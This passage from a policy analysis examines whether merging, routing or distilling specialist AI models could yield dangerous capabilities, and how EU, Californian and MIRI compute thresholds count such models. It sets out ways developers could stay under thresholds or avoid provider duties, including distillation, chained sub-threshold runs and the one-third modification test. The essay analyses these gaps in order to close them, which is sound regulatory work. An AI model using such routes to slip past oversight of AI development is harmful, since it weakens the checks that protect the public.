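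The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that far more people would succeed. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

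Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They built the model after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

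The gap between test scores and practical results was large. Leading models had already beaten experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model's answer was wrong and did not know what to ask next. Written advice may also be a poor way to teach manual skills, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

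The trial is also relevant to combinations of models, though it was not designed to study them. People in the AI group could switch between three companies' models or use several at once, so they were acting as routers. Even with this choice of models, most of them did not complete the hardest steps.

However, these were general models with overlapping skills, and no group had to work with just one of them, so the trial can't show how much people gained from having several. The volunteers also did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project, where a combination of specialist models might help most.

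The trial's models are more than a year old, and newer models may help novices more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because people with more AI practice or additional software tools might have done better. On the other hand, the laboratory was fully equipped, and volunteers did not have to obtain materials or set anything up.

### The missing experiment

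A direct test would start with several specialists built on one base model, each of which had passed the usual safety tests. Researchers would build three combined systems, one by merging the specialists, one by routing between them, and one by training a single model on all their data. They would then give the specialists and the combined systems the same tasks, some within one specialist's subject and some that need several specialists. Comparing each combined system with the best specialist in each subject would show whether it had gained a new ability or only collected existing ones.

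Researchers could use harmless tasks of similar difficulty to avoid producing a dangerous model, but that would leave some doubt about whether the result applied to weapons work. If they used real hazards, publishing a positive result could show others which specialists to combine. Companies or governments may have run such tests privately. Until someone publishes one, the lack of a known dangerous merge is only weak reassurance, because it may mean that few people have looked.

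Testers could check some combinations themselves, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of specialists. Five specialists can form 26 groups of two or more, and twelve can form 4,083. Each group can be merged by several methods and in many proportions. Testing was already the bottleneck for Cohere with six specialists. Nobody could test every combination of the models on a public website, so testers would have to guess which ones matter.

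## What compute rules count when models are combined

Regulators who cannot test every combined model could use compute to choose which ones to test. This works only if they add up the compute used to train all the parent models. The European Union's guidelines count compute this way for merging but not for distillation. MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs, and merging involves almost no training. But someone who wants to get around either rule usually has easier options than merging.

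### The thresholds

Crossing a compute threshold has very different consequences under different rules.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty, for further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Documentation and copyright duties |
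| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, plus safety plans for large companies |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. The law does not ban any amount of training, but the provider of such a model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

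The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The threshold is only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also confirms that officials can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. They could therefore designate a dangerous merged model regardless of its compute, but they would first have to learn that it existed.

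### What the EU guidelines add up

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities in its total. The guidelines give examples.

| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Training behind merged or averaged weights | Training of the teachers in distillation |
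| Training behind weights used as a starting point | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| Generating private synthetic data | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

Synthetic data is material that a model produces for training. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100.

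When models are merged, paragraph 121 counts the compute used to train every set of weights, while paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train the teachers in distillation. The Commission doesn't explain this exclusion. The reason may be practical, since a developer who buys answers from an online service usually can't find out how much compute was used to train the underlying model.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says the guidelines require developers to count the original model's training compute for a distilled version. This conflicts with paragraph 122, and the European Commission repeats in its online FAQ that providers need not count the compute used to train a model that generates synthetic data. The blog's conclusion may still hold when a company distils its own model,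 because the Commission treats everything that one provider develops from one pretraining run as a single model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them and revise them when necessary. Its online answers still gave the same counting rules in April 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update from summer 2026, gives the guidelines' date as 18 July 2026. They came out on 18 July 2025, so this is probably a misprint rather than a new version.

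### One example, counted several ways

Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers make four specialists from it, using another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each. Each specialist's total is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25.

If B is the compute for the base model, E is the extra compute for each specialist and k is the number of specialists, there are two ways to count a merge:

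base counted once: B + kE = 6 × 10^24 + 4 × (1.5 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25

base counted for each specialist: k(B + E) = 4 × (7.5 × 10^24) = 3 × 10^25

The guidelines don't specify whether to count the shared base model's pretraining compute once or once for each model being combined. Counting it once makes more sense, because the pretraining happened only once. Counting it for each model would also give absurd results for developers who average several snapshots from one training run. Someone who averaged the last ten snapshots of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to report almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

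Both methods put this merge above the threshold, but they give different results for the five specialists in the original scenario. Their base model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each specialist added less than 10^22. The merge totals less than 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the base is counted once and about 3.2 × 10^25 if it is counted five times. Counting the base once is more sensible, and under that method a developer would need to merge about 370 specialists of that size to cross the EU threshold.

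Distillation produces a lower total. Suppose the developers use the four specialists as teachers for a fresh copy of the base model, and this stage takes 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including generating the training text.

| Combined model | Counted compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Merge, base counted once | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Merge, base counted four times | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
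| Distilled student, EU guidelines | 6.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Distilled student, with the teachers' extra training added | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU count excludes the teachers' 6 × 10^24 FLOP of extra training, although that training produced the skills that the student learns. The last row shows the effect of a rule like the one in *Keep the Future Human*, which would count the teachers' compute. If the student started from random weights, the EU guidelines would also exclude the base model's compute, but the student would need a much longer training run of its own.

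The guidelines are also somewhat unclear about newer distillation methods. At Xiaomi, for example, the student model writes the answers and the teacher model only scores them. The rule on synthetic data covers the compute used to generate answers, but it doesn't clearly cover the compute used to score them. The general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities suggests that a developer should count both.

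The guidelines also allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, as long as it is the provider's best judgement and the provider documents its assumptions. A provider who honestly estimated the merge at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be within that margin of the true figure, 1.2 × 10^25, and would see no need to notify anyone.

None of these totals comes close to the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025. Its definition counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention merging or distillation, so a developer would have to decide whether merging several specialists counts as a material modification and how much of their earlier training to include.

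### Who is responsible for a merged model

The EU count matters only if someone is required to do it. When one company makes the base model, the specialists and the merge, it is responsible for all of them. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model. The guidelines cite merging and distillation as two reasons it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

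The guidelines don't settle whether this approach also applies to specialists that nobody has merged. If the four specialists in the example are all versions of one model, a regulator might add up their training compute and arrive at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP before any merge. Under the general rule, the regulator probably wouldn't add them up, because training one specialist contributes nothing to the capabilities of the others until someone combines them.

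Treating all versions as one model can also delay regulation. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the law. According to the European Commission, this extra time may cover a new release from an older pretraining run. A company that merges new specialists built on an old base model might therefore have until August 2027 to comply.

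Responsibility is less clear when the specialists and the merged model have different makers. Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model. The specialists in the example each added 25 per cent, so their makers would normally have no provider duties.

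Whether someone who merges specialist models has any duties depends on what counts as the modification. If only the merging counts, the person never becomes a provider, however much training went into the specialists, because merging takes a negligible number of operations. If one specialist is treated as the original and the others' extra training as the modification, adding three specialists to the first comes to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60 per cent of the original's 7.5 × 10^24, so the person becomes a provider and has to count the compute behind the whole merge.

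Even under this broader reading, a model whose base was just below the threshold could cross it without anyone having to report it. Suppose the base took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and three specialists added 0.3 × 10^24 each. The merge totals 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, but adding the other two specialists to the first amounts to a modification of only 6 per cent.

An earlier draft of the guidelines would have closed this gap. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, included a separate test for people who modify models below 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knew, or should have known, the original model's compute would have had to add their own to it, and would have taken on the safety duties if the sum passed 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines dropped this test and kept the one-third rule.

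All these duties also apply only if someone puts the model on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public website can count even if the download is free, because the law covers free supply in the course of commercial activity. A group that merges models in private for its own project doesn't supply anything to a market, so a provider's duties would not normally apply to it.

### Models that stay separate

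Routing between whole models doesn't combine their weights, so the rule that adds up compute for merged weights doesn't apply. A company could offer several specialists through a single service while keeping each below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could still treat them as one model if the same company had built them all from one pretraining run, but not if they came from different providers.

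The rules are less clear for a mixture of experts. The AI Office's draft guidelines told developers to count the compute used to train smaller models that they combine in this way. The final guidelines no longer mention the technique, but they do tell providers to count the training compute behind existing weights that they build into a new model. A mixture made from already trained specialists, as in Meta's BTX, reuses their weights, so its provider should probably still count the compute used to train them.

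### Training runs under MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose sets much lower limits than the EU does. The base model in the EU example would exceed the treaty's general limit of 10^24 FLOP, and each specialist's extra training would exceed its 10^23 FLOP limit on further training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the figures. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI chose limits well below the compute of today's leading models. It estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. It set the lowest threshold, 10^22, high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

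MIRI's explanation doesn't discuss merged models. Under the rules it describes, the scenario's five specialists need no approval, and merging them adds almost no compute for inspectors to count. If inspectors added the five runs together, the total of just under 5 × 10^22 FLOP would require approval but would be below the level at which further training is banned. The combined total for eleven specialists of the same size would exceed that level.

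The treaty's research restrictions offer only limited help. MIRI expects monitors to check that approved training runs use only algorithms that existed before the treaty. But all the merging methods described above already exist, and the checks wouldn't cover runs too small to need approval.

A group would also have a simpler way around a limit on single runs, one that requires no merging. It could train a model with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, then start another run from the result. Five such runs, each using data from all five subjects, would produce something close to a jointly trained model. An effective limit would therefore have to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model. Its drafters would then have to decide how to count specialists that began as copies of one model, were trained separately, and were later merged.

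### Whether merging is the easiest way round a limit

A group that trains its own specialists saves no compute by merging them. MIRI's draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. According to MIRI, a 16-H100 cluster would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, training one specialist with 10^22 FLOP takes about a week, and training five takes about 37 days. Training a single model on all the data with the same total compute takes just as long and usually gives better results than merging.

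A group that is willing to break the rules therefore has little reason to merge models. Merging is more useful to people who want each training run to technically comply with the law. It is most useful to people who download specialist models that others have published, because they don't have to train anything.

Larger violations are more likely to involve training a single model across several sites. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Ten such clusters would cost about $5 million and could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. In practice it would take longer, because this estimate uses MIRI's assumed chip speed for every chip and ignores delays from connecting the sites. But all of that compute could go into pretraining one model, which isn't possible when models are trained separately and then merged. MIRI already names large hidden clusters as a problem, and doubts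 that inspectors could reliably monitor even clusters of 16 chips.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and it thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, 10^22 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^22 today, which is more than the scenario's five specialists use together. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on algorithms for this reason, but it would not undo progress made before it took effect.

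Distillation looks like a more attractive way round the EU threshold than merging, because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teachers. In the best results that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, distillation reduces the compute needed by 60 per cent, so a student counted at just under 10^25 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with about 2.5 × 10^25. They suggest assuming a tenfold reduction, in which case the student could match a model trained with almost 10^26.

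Pistillo and Villalobos also examine model expansion, in which a developer starts a larger network from the weights of a smaller trained one instead of from random weights. This can save compute because the larger model doesn't have to learn everything again. The EU guidelines count the compute used to train any weights that a developer starts from, so they cover model expansion directly. Pistillo and Villalobos also consider letting a finished model do more computation on each answer. This can improve its performance without further training, so a limit on training compute doesn't affect it.

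### Counting all the parents' compute

A regulator could require anyone who combines models to add up the compute used to develop all of them, as the EU guidelines already do for merging. This is an easy way to choose models for closer study, provided developers record how much compute they used.

The main objection to adding up the compute of combined models is that their performance doesn't add up in the same way. A merge counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may be worse in each subject than the original specialist in that subject, and much worse than a single model trained with that amount. The problem is greater for distillation. Even a very small student trained on a leading model's answers would exceed the threshold if the teacher's full compute counted, though the student might be no more dangerous than a basic chatbot. A rule that covers too many harmless models takes up the time of the few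 people who can test them.

The rule would also miss lightly trained specialists, as the scenario shows, and it depends on information that people who merge other developers' models may not have. The Commission's one-third test partly solves the second problem. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit on the modification becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP for most models. This avoids rewarding ignorance, but it doesn't help someone who can't find out how much compute the other parent models used.

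### Testing the combined model again

Testing the merged model would show whether it can do something its parent models couldn't, and whether merging had weakened the refusal training that earlier tests relied on. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must already assess them throughout their life cycle, which should include any merges the providers make themselves. A regulator could extend this duty to anyone who publishes a merge of several specialist models, at least when the base model is powerful.

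The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people to report their own merges. Merging takes minutes, but thorough safety testing can take experts weeks, so a hobbyist who had to pay for the testing might publish the model anonymously or not report it. Websites that host models could ask uploaders to list the models they merged and could send the riskier combinations to testers, but this would miss any model that someone merged and used at home.

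### Assessing sets of specialists together

Testers could instead examine related specialists as a set before their developer releases them. The European Commission takes a similar approach in its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, policing or border control. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, if several systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission would treat them as one, so that companies couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. The guidelines cover how a system is used, not its training compute, so they wouldn't apply to five science specialists. But the same reasoning would suit routed models, which a rule on merged weights doesn't cover.

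The main difficulty is deciding which models belong to a set. Holding a developer responsible for what strangers later release would be unfair. The approach is practical when one developer publishes several specialists built on the same base. The developer has all the weights, can try a few simple merges and a router, and can calculate the expected ceiling from each specialist's scores. It can do this before release, while it can still hold a model back.

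Regulators could combine these remedies by using compute to select base models powerful enough to justify testing their specialists as a set, and by requiring a new test for any published merge. These measures would not reach a private group that combines harmless-looking specialists from several unrelated developers. Only limits on which base models and specialists developers may publish could affect such a group, and those limits would also restrict the many people who merge models for ordinary purposes.
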